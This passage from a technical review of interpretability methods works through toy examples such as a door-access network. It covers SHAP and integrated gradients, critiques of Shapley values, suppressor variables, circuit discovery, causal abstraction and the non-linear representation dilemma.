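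Averaging is also ambiguous when inputs are related. Suppose half of all visitors have both a card and a badge, and the other half have neither. A model outputs 1 if a visitor has a card and 0 otherwise, ignoring the badge. If we average over cards and badges separately, then for a visitor with both, the card gets ½ and the badge gets 0. If we instead average over the real visitors who match her on the features in S, each gets ¼, because the badge reveals the card. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines SHAP scores in the second way, while *We Need Explanation Cards* uses the first, so "SHAP score" can mean either.

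### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is another popular method with an axiomatic justification, and is meant for models whose inputs can vary continuously. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The score of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

The door network jumps from 0 to 1 at its thresholds, so its gradient is useless. We can instead use the smooth function a(b + c − bc), which agrees with f on all eight rows. With (0,0,0) as the baseline, every input equals t after we move a fraction t of the way to (1,1,1). The gradient for a is 2t − t², which averages 2/3, and the gradient for b is t − t², which averages 1/6. These averages are the Shapley values for the game in which absent inputs are 0. Choosing a different baseline amounts to choosing a different game. With (½,½,½) as the baseline, the scores are 11/24, 1/12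 and 1/12, the same as in the averaging game.

The scores also depend on the model's outputs for inputs between the ones people care about. For example, a²(b + c − bc) agrees with f on all eight rows too, but from (0,0,0) it gives the card 5/6 and the others 1/12 each. The card's extra credit comes from outputs for inputs such as half a card. For photographs, the baseline is often a black image. A black pixel then gets a score of 0, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, even if the model relies on that pixel being dark.

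### What the scores reveal about a model

People use attributions to decide what to do. An applicant might read a positive score for income as a sign that earning more would help her get a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' overall survival. The paper proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

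The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. A method is linear here if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, it gives each input the score it would give if that input's function were the whole model.

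Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases. She has a rule for deciding from the scores. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Somebody who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets ½ for both, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

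The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. For example, suppose two lenders use models that depend only on income z. The first outputs z, and the second outputs 3z up to z = ½ and 2 − z after that. Both output 0 at z = 0 and 1 at z = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires income to have a score of 1 under both models for an applicant with z = 1. But a small rise in her income would increase the first model's output and reduce the second's. We can add inputs that both models ignore, and by linearity the score for income stays the same. More generally, we can choose any behaviour near the input and then change the model further away to produce any score.

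This construction assumes that the baseline gives some weight to inputs outside the region the user cares about, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and a linear model's scores do reveal its behaviour.

A theorem about the worst case may not apply to the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on behaviour near the input, such as the plain gradient, did much better on some of the tables but not on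 the images. These experiments make the theorem much more worrying, although they cover only small, standard datasets and two uses of the scores.

There are also positive results for simpler models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less able to fit random labels than the full set of models. It proves that SHAP is informative in this sense for decision trees of limited depth. The scores reveal the tree's average output, which rules out some trees. An applicant needs much more than this, because the remaining trees might still differ on whether a higher income would help her.

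If we know exactly what we want to find out, we can often test the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, we can increase it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to check whether ten pixels of a watermark matter to a model whose output can't change too quickly. About 20,000 runs would detect an effect of the size they specify more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is inefficient, but SHAP offers no such guarantee.

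### Irrelevant inputs with large scores

Some logicians, including Marques-Silva and Huang, object that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, the ones that appear in no sufficient reason. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports small functions for which irrelevant features get non-zero scores, relevant features get zero, or irrelevant features get larger scores than relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends these results to functions with more inputs.

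One of their examples is the door function, written differently. At (0,0,1), a visitor has a fingerprint but no card or code, and the door stays shut. The only sufficient reason is {a}, since nobody gets in without a card. The averaging game gives the card a score of −10/24, the code −1/24 and the fingerprint +2/24, although the code and the fingerprint are both irrelevant.

This example also shows how their general construction works. Without the fingerprint (c = 0), the door needs a card and a code, and with it (c = 1), the door needs only a card. Having the fingerprint can therefore never keep the door shut, so it isn't part of any sufficient reason for the door staying shut. But it makes the door more likely to open on average, so it gets a positive score. We can build the same kind of example from any two different, non-constant functions by adding an input that switches between them,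 as long as the second function outputs 1 whenever the first does.

The feature whose score has the largest absolute value can also be irrelevant. Suppose a lock opens if the power is on and exactly two of three buttons are pressed. If all three are pressed with the power on, the lock stays shut. Pressing all three guarantees this whether the power is on or off, so the power is irrelevant. But the power's score is 0.17, while each button's is −0.12.

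Létoffé and colleagues give an even simpler example with two binary inputs. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −½ when x₂ = 0 and 1½ when x₂ = 1. At (1,1), x₁ guarantees the output by itself, but its score is 0 and the score of x₂ is ¼. Fixing x₁ first raises the average output from ¾ to 1, while fixing it after x₂ lowers the average from 1¼ to 1, so the two changes cancel out. The null player axiom gives a score of 0 to any feature that never changes the output, but other features can also score 0.

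These results don't show how common the problem is. Huang and Marques-Silva's lower bound guarantees a relevant feature that scores 0 in only 14 of the more than four billion functions with five inputs. They describe their bounds as loose, so the true number may be much larger. Still, the door example shows that irrelevant features can get credit even in an ordinary function.

### Replies and a different game

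Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores and the sufficient reasons are answers to different questions. At (0,0,1), a fingerprint makes the door more likely to open if we don't know the other inputs, and the score correctly reflects this. Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as disagreeing with relevance, so their argument assumes that relevance is the right standard. In their favour, early advocates of Shapley values promised that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get a score of 0, and many readers would say that the fingerprint has no influence on this prediction.

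*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to several other objections, including that the examples are too small and that Shapley values have other definitions. Later papers in the series address the first objection by constructing models with continuous inputs and outputs that have the same problem. These models are still artificial, but they show that the problem isn't specific to truth tables.

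Another defence is that SHAP has worked. Létoffé and colleagues quote a paper that points to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee. They reply, correctly, that popularity can't establish rigour, but the quoted defence also mentions discoveries. If scientists confirmed those discoveries by other means, that is some evidence that SHAP is useful for suggesting hypotheses, though not that its scores are reliable without further checks.

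The critics have mostly moved from rejecting Shapley values to repairing them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) keep the formula but argue for defining the scores differently. In the game Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The game also works for outputs that aren't numbers, such as "husky", because it depends only on whether the output stays the same.

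| Visitor | Absent inputs are 0 | Average over absent inputs | v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 11/24, 2/24, 2/24 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| (0,0,1) | 0, 0, 0 | −10/24, −1/24, 2/24 | 1, 0, 0 |

The first and last columns agree at (1,1,1) because removing credentials can never open the door, so setting the absent ones to 0 is the hardest test of whether the rest are sufficient. The columns disagree at (0,0,1), where the door stays shut just as it does for somebody with no credentials, so the first game has no credit to divide.

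The repair makes the scores agree with sufficient reasons, but the new scores lose some information. They are never negative, so they can't show that the fingerprint counts in favour of opening. They also aren't useful for deciding whether to increase a feature. In the loan example, income is the only input to each lender's model, and neither model is constant, so income gets the same score, 1, in both.

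The scores are also hard to compute, since each value of v requires a check for sufficiency. For complex models, a tool called nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs. A set S counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on S gets the same output. If few sampled inputs match, a set can pass because it was tested on so few inputs.

Létoffé and colleagues compared how SHAP and nuSHAP rank the top five features, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits, but 0.70 and 0.84 for two small datasets, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation fits the digits but not the small datasets. Low overlap shows only that the tools disagree, which we would expect because they use different games.

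Other researchers have changed the rule for dividing credit. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* mentions work that uses power indices, which political scientists developed to measure voters' influence. One of these, the Banzhaf index, measures how often adding a player to a set of the other players makes a difference, with every set weighted equally. In the sufficiency game at (1,1,1), it gives the card ¾ and the others ¼ each, which add up to 1¼, so the index violates efficiency. But it isn't obvious why the influence of different inputs should add up to a fixed total, as shares of a sum of money do.

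### Suppressor variables

The noise measurement in Haufe and colleagues' example is a suppressor, a variable that improves predictions only by removing noise from another variable. Adding specific values to the example makes it easier to judge whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake.

Let y be 1 if a patient has a disease and −1 if not, and let d be a disturbance in the equipment that is also 1 or −1. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A laboratory measures x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, so the best model is x₁ − x₂, and x₂ is the suppressor.

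Suppose a patient has the disease and d = −1, so x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. If we average over each measurement separately, the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. All the credit for the diagnosis goes to x₂, which is unrelated to the disease. If we average only over patients who match the features in S, each measurement gets ½.

Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement that would rule this out, called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features statistically associated with the quantity the model is meant to predict. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) and earlier work found that many popular methods lack it, including SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and the plain gradient. Tests that delete important features don't reveal the problem, because deleting x₂ does make the predictions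 worse.

Giving x₂ credit is correct if the score is meant to show which inputs the model depends on, but wrong if it is meant to show which measurements are related to the disease. Changing x₂ while leaving x₁ alone changes the output, so the model depends on x₂. For somebody who already knows that x₁ = 0, x₂ also determines the diagnosis. But if d changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same.

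Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer might want to know which features a model uses so that she can remove the others. But they argue that the statistical association property is necessary for the usual purposes of explainable AI, including checking a model for faults and discovering new associations. This seems too strong. If y is the XOR of two random bits, neither bit alone is associated with y, so a method with the property must give both a score of 0. But the two bits together determine y, and a scientist might hope to discover such an interaction.

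The Pattern approach satisfies the requirement in the disease example by scoring each input separately by its covariance with the model's output. This covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the suppressor gets no credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach to single outputs of non-linear models. The approach is good for finding measurements related to the disease, but it is a bad way to decide which inputs to remove, because without x₂ the model could do no better than chance on the half of patients with x₁ = 0.

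The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. Suppose a hiring model gives some weight to an applicant's sex. It might be using sex to predict performance, or to correct a test score that is biased against women, as the medical model uses x₂ to correct x₁. In the second case, removing sex from the inputs would put the bias back into the predictions. An auditor can't distinguish the two cases using the scores alone, and would also need to know how sex, test scores and performance are related among the applicants.

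## Explanations as circuits and algorithms inside the network

Sufficient reasons and attributions depend only on the function a network computes, so an engineer who wants to repair the network needs explanations in terms of its components.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

We can treat a network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as units or attention heads, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that still produces a given behaviour after we ablate the rest. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Common choices are 0, the component's average activation over a dataset, and its activation on a randomly chosen input.

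A circuit is faithful if its output stays close enough to the whole network's output on the inputs that make up the behaviour. The thing being explained is a behaviour, and the candidate explanations are subgraphs of the network, whose complexity is usually measured by the number of components.

Whether a circuit is faithful can depend on the kind of ablation. In the door with a spare unit, the circuit made of h₁ and the copy of a is faithful under zero ablation, which fixes h₂ at 0. It is unfaithful under mean ablation, which fixes h₂ at ¾, its average over the eight inputs. A visitor with only a card then produces a total of 0 + ¾ + 2 = 2.75 (the copy of a counts twice), which is above the threshold of 2.5, so the door opens.

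In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 picks the name of the person who receives something, Wang and colleagues added two more criteria. A circuit is complete if, for any set K of its components, removing K from the circuit leaves about the same performance as removing K from the whole network. The circuit with h₁ and the copy of a is incomplete. Without h₁, it never opens the door, but the whole network still does because h₂ takes over.

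The other criterion is minimality, which means that the circuit contains no superfluous components. Wang and colleagues count a component as necessary if removing it makes a difference once some other components have been removed. They don't require that removing it alone spoil the behaviour, because that would conflict with completeness here. A complete circuit has to include both h₁ and h₂, but either can be removed alone without any loss. Under their definition h₁ belongs in the circuit because removing it matters once h₂ has been removed.

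### How hard it is to find a small circuit

A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible circuits. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so the heads alone give more than 10⁴³ candidates. Checking one candidate on a single input takes only a run of the network, but finding a circuit still requires searching through the candidates. If the circuit must account for the network's behaviour on every possible input, checking each candidate can also be computationally hard.

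Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether an algorithm could avoid the search. They studied many versions of the question for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the door's, and found that many of these versions are intractable. Some stay intractable even if particular features of the network or the circuit are small, and some have no efficient algorithm that gets close to the best answer. As with sufficient reasons, these results cover the worst case, and trained networks may be easier.

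They also found easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. To find one, we list the components in any order and remove them from the front. The circuit is faithful with none removed and unfaithful with all removed, so at some point removing one more component makes it unfaithful. A binary search finds such a point among a million components in about 20 checks.

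The resulting circuit may be large. For the door with a spare unit, if the copy of a comes first in the list, removing it breaks the circuit immediately, so the search returns the whole network, including the spare.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) compare quasi-minimality with three stronger standards on a small example. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. Unit v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

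| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | some component is indispensable | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

The locally minimal circuit contains v₂ and v₃, which cancel each other. Removing only one of them makes the circuit unfaithful, but removing both leaves it faithful. This can't happen with sufficient reasons, because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as in this example, where {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. One pass of deletion is therefore not guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit.

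### Circuits with provable guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may still fail on inputs that differ slightly from the sample. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, the same kind of program that checks sufficient reasons, to rule this out. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. A circuit is input-robust if this bound holds for every input within a set distance of the chosen images.

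They also define patching-robust circuits, for which the input stays fixed and the output must stay within δ of the original for every activation that the ablated components could take over a region of inputs. For the door with a spare unit, this would resolve the disagreement between zero and mean ablation. If the region covers all eight inputs, neither h₁ nor h₂ can be left out, because a value of 1 in the missing unit would let in a visitor who has only a card. The copy of a can't be left out either, so the only circuit is the whole network.

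Patching-robustness can also make one pass of deletion reliable again. If a circuit works whatever the other components do, it still works when one of them joins the circuit and returns to its normal value. Hadad and colleagues prove this for circuits that are robust in both ways, provided that the activations allowed for the ablated components include those that the tested inputs produce and any mixture of activations from different inputs. Deletion then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

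Under the same conditions, circuits have a duality like the one between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set. Listing only the blocking sets of up to three components gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the deletion algorithm's circuit was as small as this bound, which proves that no smaller one exists.

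The experiments ran on small image networks used to benchmark verifiers. The components were single neurons for MNIST digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) for the other three datasets. One of these, TaxiNet, consists of pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. For each dataset, the researchers found 100 circuits by testing samples and 100 by proof, all with zero ablation.

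| Images | Average size, by sampling | Of these, robust | Average size, by proof | Average time for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found by proof are robust by construction, and they needed at most about three extra components on average. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of its circuits failed on some input close to the images used to find them. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were patching-robust, depending on the dataset. Proving patching-robustness for one CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes.

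The paper goes too far when it claims that even infinitesimal perturbations break circuits found by sampling, since nearly half of those for CIFAR-10 survived. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust circuits tested only on a sample. Verification isn't yet an option for language models, because verifiers can't handle networks that large.

### Causal abstraction

Even a circuit with a proof identifies only which components matter, not what they compute. Knowing that h is in the circuit, we might guess that it holds "there is a second credential" or that it already holds the decision. Causal abstraction is a way to test such guesses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory in its most general form and uses it to describe circuits, causal scrubbing and many other methods in the same terms.

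The explanation is a high-level model H, an algorithm written as a causal model. An alignment connects H to the network, which is the low-level model L. It assigns each variable of H its own group of units in L, with no overlaps, and some units may be left over. For each group, it also supplies a map from the units' activations to the variable's value. The map can give different activations the same value, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that H then can't distinguish them.

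Together, these maps give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L if

τ(the result of running L under intervention i) = the result of running H under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that sets whole groups of units. In other words, we get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

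Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They replace the activations of one group on a base input with its activations on a source input, and do the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is how often the two outputs then agree.

In the original door network, we use (1,0,0) as the base and (0,1,0) as the source. The source visitor has a code, so h = 1. We insert that value into the run for the base visitor, who has only a card. The copy of a is still 1, so the output unit's total is 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds 1.5, and the door opens.

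If h holds b OR c and the output unit combines it with a, the output should be 1, which is the observed result. If h already holds the answer and the output unit only passes it on, the output should be 0, because h held the answer for the source visitor, who had no card. The experiment therefore refutes the second hypothesis. Tests of ordinary outputs could not separate the two hypotheses, because both describe the same function.

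There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source inputs. The table includes a third hypothesis that also computes f.

| What h holds | How the output is computed | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| b OR c | a AND h | 64 |
| b | a AND (h OR c) | 56 |
| the answer | h | 40 |

The hypothesis that h holds only b is wrong, but it scores 87.5%. It fails, for example, when the source is (0,0,1) and the base is (1,0,0), because the fingerprint also sets h to 1 and the door opens. High accuracy is weak evidence unless we know how well the alternatives score. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researcher tests. If the source is always the same as the base, the test measures only the algorithm's ordinary accuracy, and all three hypotheses score 100%.

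An explanation can predict all 64 outputs and still fail the definition. One example is the claim that h holds the values of b and c separately and that the output unit computes b OR c from them. The definition requires a map from the value of h to the values of b and c, but h = 1 could mean any of three combinations.

Causal abstraction handles the spare unit by aligning "there is a second credential" with h₁ and h₂ together and always replacing both. Every prediction is then right, so we no longer have to choose between two equally good circuits. If we align it with h₁ alone, the prediction fails when the base is (1,1,0) and the source is (0,0,0), because h₂ keeps the door open.

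### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the same kind of hypothesis differently. The hypothesis consists of an algorithm and a list matching components to the algorithm's variables. If it is true, swapping the input for another that gives a variable the same value should not change the component holding that variable in any way that matters. Connections that the hypothesis leaves out should not matter either.

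The procedure, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, starts at the output and works backwards. It runs as follows for the door at (1,1,1) and the hypothesis that h holds b OR c.

1. Pick a random input with the same output, such as (1,0,1).
2. For h, pick a random input with the same value of b OR c as that one, such as (0,1,0), and compute h from it.
3. For the copy of a, pick a random input with the same value of a, such as (1,0,0), and compute the copy from it.
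4. Run the output unit on these two values and compare the result with the original output.

In a deeper network, the procedure repeats the resampling at each layer until it reaches the inputs. Any connection outside the hypothesis gets its value from a completely random input. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after resampling.

Here both values come out as 1, so the door opens as before, and the hypothesis passes for every other input too. The hypothesis that h already holds the answer treats the copy of a as irrelevant, so the copy gets a random value. The door then opens only half the time when it should. It also opens 30% of the time when it should stay shut, because many visitors without a card have a code or a fingerprint, which makes h equal to 1. Overall, the output is right in only 62.5% of cases.

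A pass shows only that the differences the hypothesis ignores have little effect on the output, not that the differences it includes are real. Suppose somebody claims that h holds a full record of a, b and c, and that the output unit works out the answer from this record and then checks the card again. Scrubbing can then swap an input only for an identical one, so it changes nothing and the hypothesis passes perfectly. An interchange intervention with (1,0,0) as the base and (0,1,0) as the source refutes the hypothesis. The record would describe a visitor without a card, so the door should stay shut, but it opens.

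According to Geiger and colleagues, this is because causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs can be substituted for each other. It never intervenes on the algorithm, so it can't check whether an intervention on the network has the effect the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing is better suited to checking whether a simple hypothesis leaves anything out than to choosing between detailed ones.

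### Variables spread across several units

So far each variable has had its own units, but in real networks a variable is often spread over many units that also carry other information. Suppose two units hold p = s + a and q = s − a, where s is 1 if there is a second credential and a is other information. Neither unit alone gives s, but their average, (p + q)/2, does. Researchers therefore allow an alignment map φ, a one-to-one function that turns a layer's activations into new variables. They make the replacement in the new variables, then use the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations.

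Distributed alignment search finds φ by training. The researcher fixes an algorithm and adjusts φ until the network's outputs under interchange interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible. The original version allows only rotations, on the assumption that networks store each variable along particular directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis).

Allowing such maps revives Putnam's argument about the rock, since the mapping itself can supply much of the computation attributed to the system. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer causal abstraction as an account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, and treat the choice of allowed maps as the central open question.

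In one of their small examples, an algorithm compares two bits, compares two more, and then checks whether the two comparisons agree. A model makes the first comparison, d₁, but computes the final answer, d₂, directly from all four bits, with no variable for the second comparison. However, the statement "d₁ equals d₂" has the same truth value as the second comparison, so a one-to-one map from (d₁, d₂) to (d₁, whether d₁ equals d₂) turns the model into the algorithm. Whether the model contains the second comparison then depends on whether we accept "whether d₁ equals d₂" as one of its variables.

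### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which insert values that some input could produce. It has five assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for text and digital images.
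- Different inputs must give different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information.
- In every layer, each possible output must have some activations that would produce it.
- The network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network must already perform the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. For instance, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding.

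In the door example, such a map can rescue the refuted hypothesis that the hidden layer already holds the answer. Let V be the answer, W a label, and (h, copy of a) the state of the hidden layer. The map pairs each combination of V and W with a state.

| W | State when V = 0 | State when V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 4 | (½, 0) | (1, 1) |

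Visitors produce only the states (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), but an intervention can create the other four. Every state in the middle column adds up to 1 or less, so the door stays shut, and every state in the last column adds up to 2 or more, so the door opens.

Repeating the experiment with (1,0,0) as the base and (0,1,0) as the source gives a base state of (0,1), so W = 3, and a source state of (1,0), so V = 0. Inserting V = 0 into the base gives (0,1), and the door stays shut, as the hypothesis predicts. The other 63 pairs also match the hypothesis. The network hasn't changed. The map itself computes the answer from the two units, then returns states that make the output unit give that answer.

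The general theorem uses much the same trick. If a layer preserves the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from that layer. If every output has some activations that produce it, the map can use those activations whenever the algorithm produces that output.

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to test whether they can be found in practice, since the result would matter less if they could not. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. They used a small invertible neural network as φ.

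Interchange accuracy was 100% for models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn the task either, but the algorithm still fitted them, though less well. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map its interchange accuracy was close to perfect from the start.

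In another test, a small network had to classify whether the vectors in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The accuracy of two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, but not with more flexible maps. The fall had seemed to show where the network stores the comparisons. Even with random weights, the best accuracy in the first layer was over 80%.

### Restricting the map

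One reply is to go back to simple maps. In the experiments on names, linear maps got close to perfect accuracy only after the largest model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they can't justify it formally. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

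*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) restricts the maps further by fixing them in advance. The high-level model keeps some of the network's own activations as its variables, so there is no map to train. This avoids the problem but excludes variables that are spread across many units.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. They show that an intervention can still make gender seem to control whether the verb is plural.

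For example, suppose a second coordinate controls the verb, which is plural when the coordinate is positive, and singular subjects have the value −0.5. Then "The man next to the counter" is at (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is at (1, −0.5). Rotating the axes by 45° gives a new variable along the diagonal between them. The two subjects differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Replacing the man's value of the new variable with the woman's therefore moves the man's point to (0, 0.5), where the second coordinate is positive, so the model writes "are".

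The paper calls this a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Distributed alignment search, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found parasite features in trained models on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition.

In the gender example, the model's ordinary behaviour shows that the hypothesis is false, because the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter" when nobody intervenes. The error would be harder to notice if the unused neuron recorded whether the subject was plural. The hypothesis would then match both the model's ordinary outputs and the results of the interventions, and would be wrong only about where the model stores the information. Makelov and colleagues described an illusion of this kind in 2024. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions the model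 ignores isn't inherently a problem for an intervention. Using them seems acceptable for controlling the model, but not for explaining how it works.

### Demanding generalisation or simplicity

Another reply is that a genuine map should work on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the accuracy was low. This is the most encouraging result for causal abstraction in their paper, since it suggests that the flexible map had partly memorised the names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that generalisation and prediction are the best approach to deciding which maps to allow.

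Even success on new inputs doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will hold on others. A comment on the online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that if an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a model on the inputs 1 to n, there is another model that behaves identically on those inputs but for which the algorithm fails at n + 1. We therefore have to assume something about the model to infer anything about untested inputs. Sutter and colleagues also found that their maps did work on unseen sentences with familiar names, so whether a map works depends on how different the new inputs are.

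The map for the door raises a different problem. It is contrived, but it already works for every possible input, so testing it on new visitors can't reveal the flaw. Generalisation is a good check on how somebody found a map, but it doesn't rule out a contrived map that covers every input.

The door's map looks much more complicated than the correct explanation, which needs no map, so we might penalize complexity. Any reasonable penalty would give the right result for the door, but for larger networks somebody has to decide how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, the classifiers that read information from activations, and never settled it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates the complexity of describing the network's structure from the complexity of interpreting its parts,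 and treats the second as subjective.

All these replies help, but none is enough by itself. A claim is much more convincing if the researcher chose a simple class of maps beforehand, tested the map on new kinds of input, and ran the same search on networks with random weights.

### When two interpretations are the same

When two researchers study the same behaviour in different networks and propose different algorithms, they may have found different mechanisms or described one mechanism in two ways. To tell these cases apart, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

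This gives sensible results in small cases. The two formulas for XOR that differ only in which activations count as 1 are equivalent, because any network that implements one also implements the other. But the formulas a AND (b OR c) and (a AND b) OR (a AND c) are different interpretations, because the door network implements only the first.

Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the mechanism. They then compare internal activations, counting two sets of activations as similar if a linear function can convert one into the other. In each round, they check whether the first model is closer to its own variant than to the second model, and run the same check for the second model. The score, called congruity, is

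1 − |average number of "yes" answers per round − 1|

If the models share an interpretation, each answer should be like a coin toss, so the average and the congruity are both 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the average is 2 and the congruity is 0.

They tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

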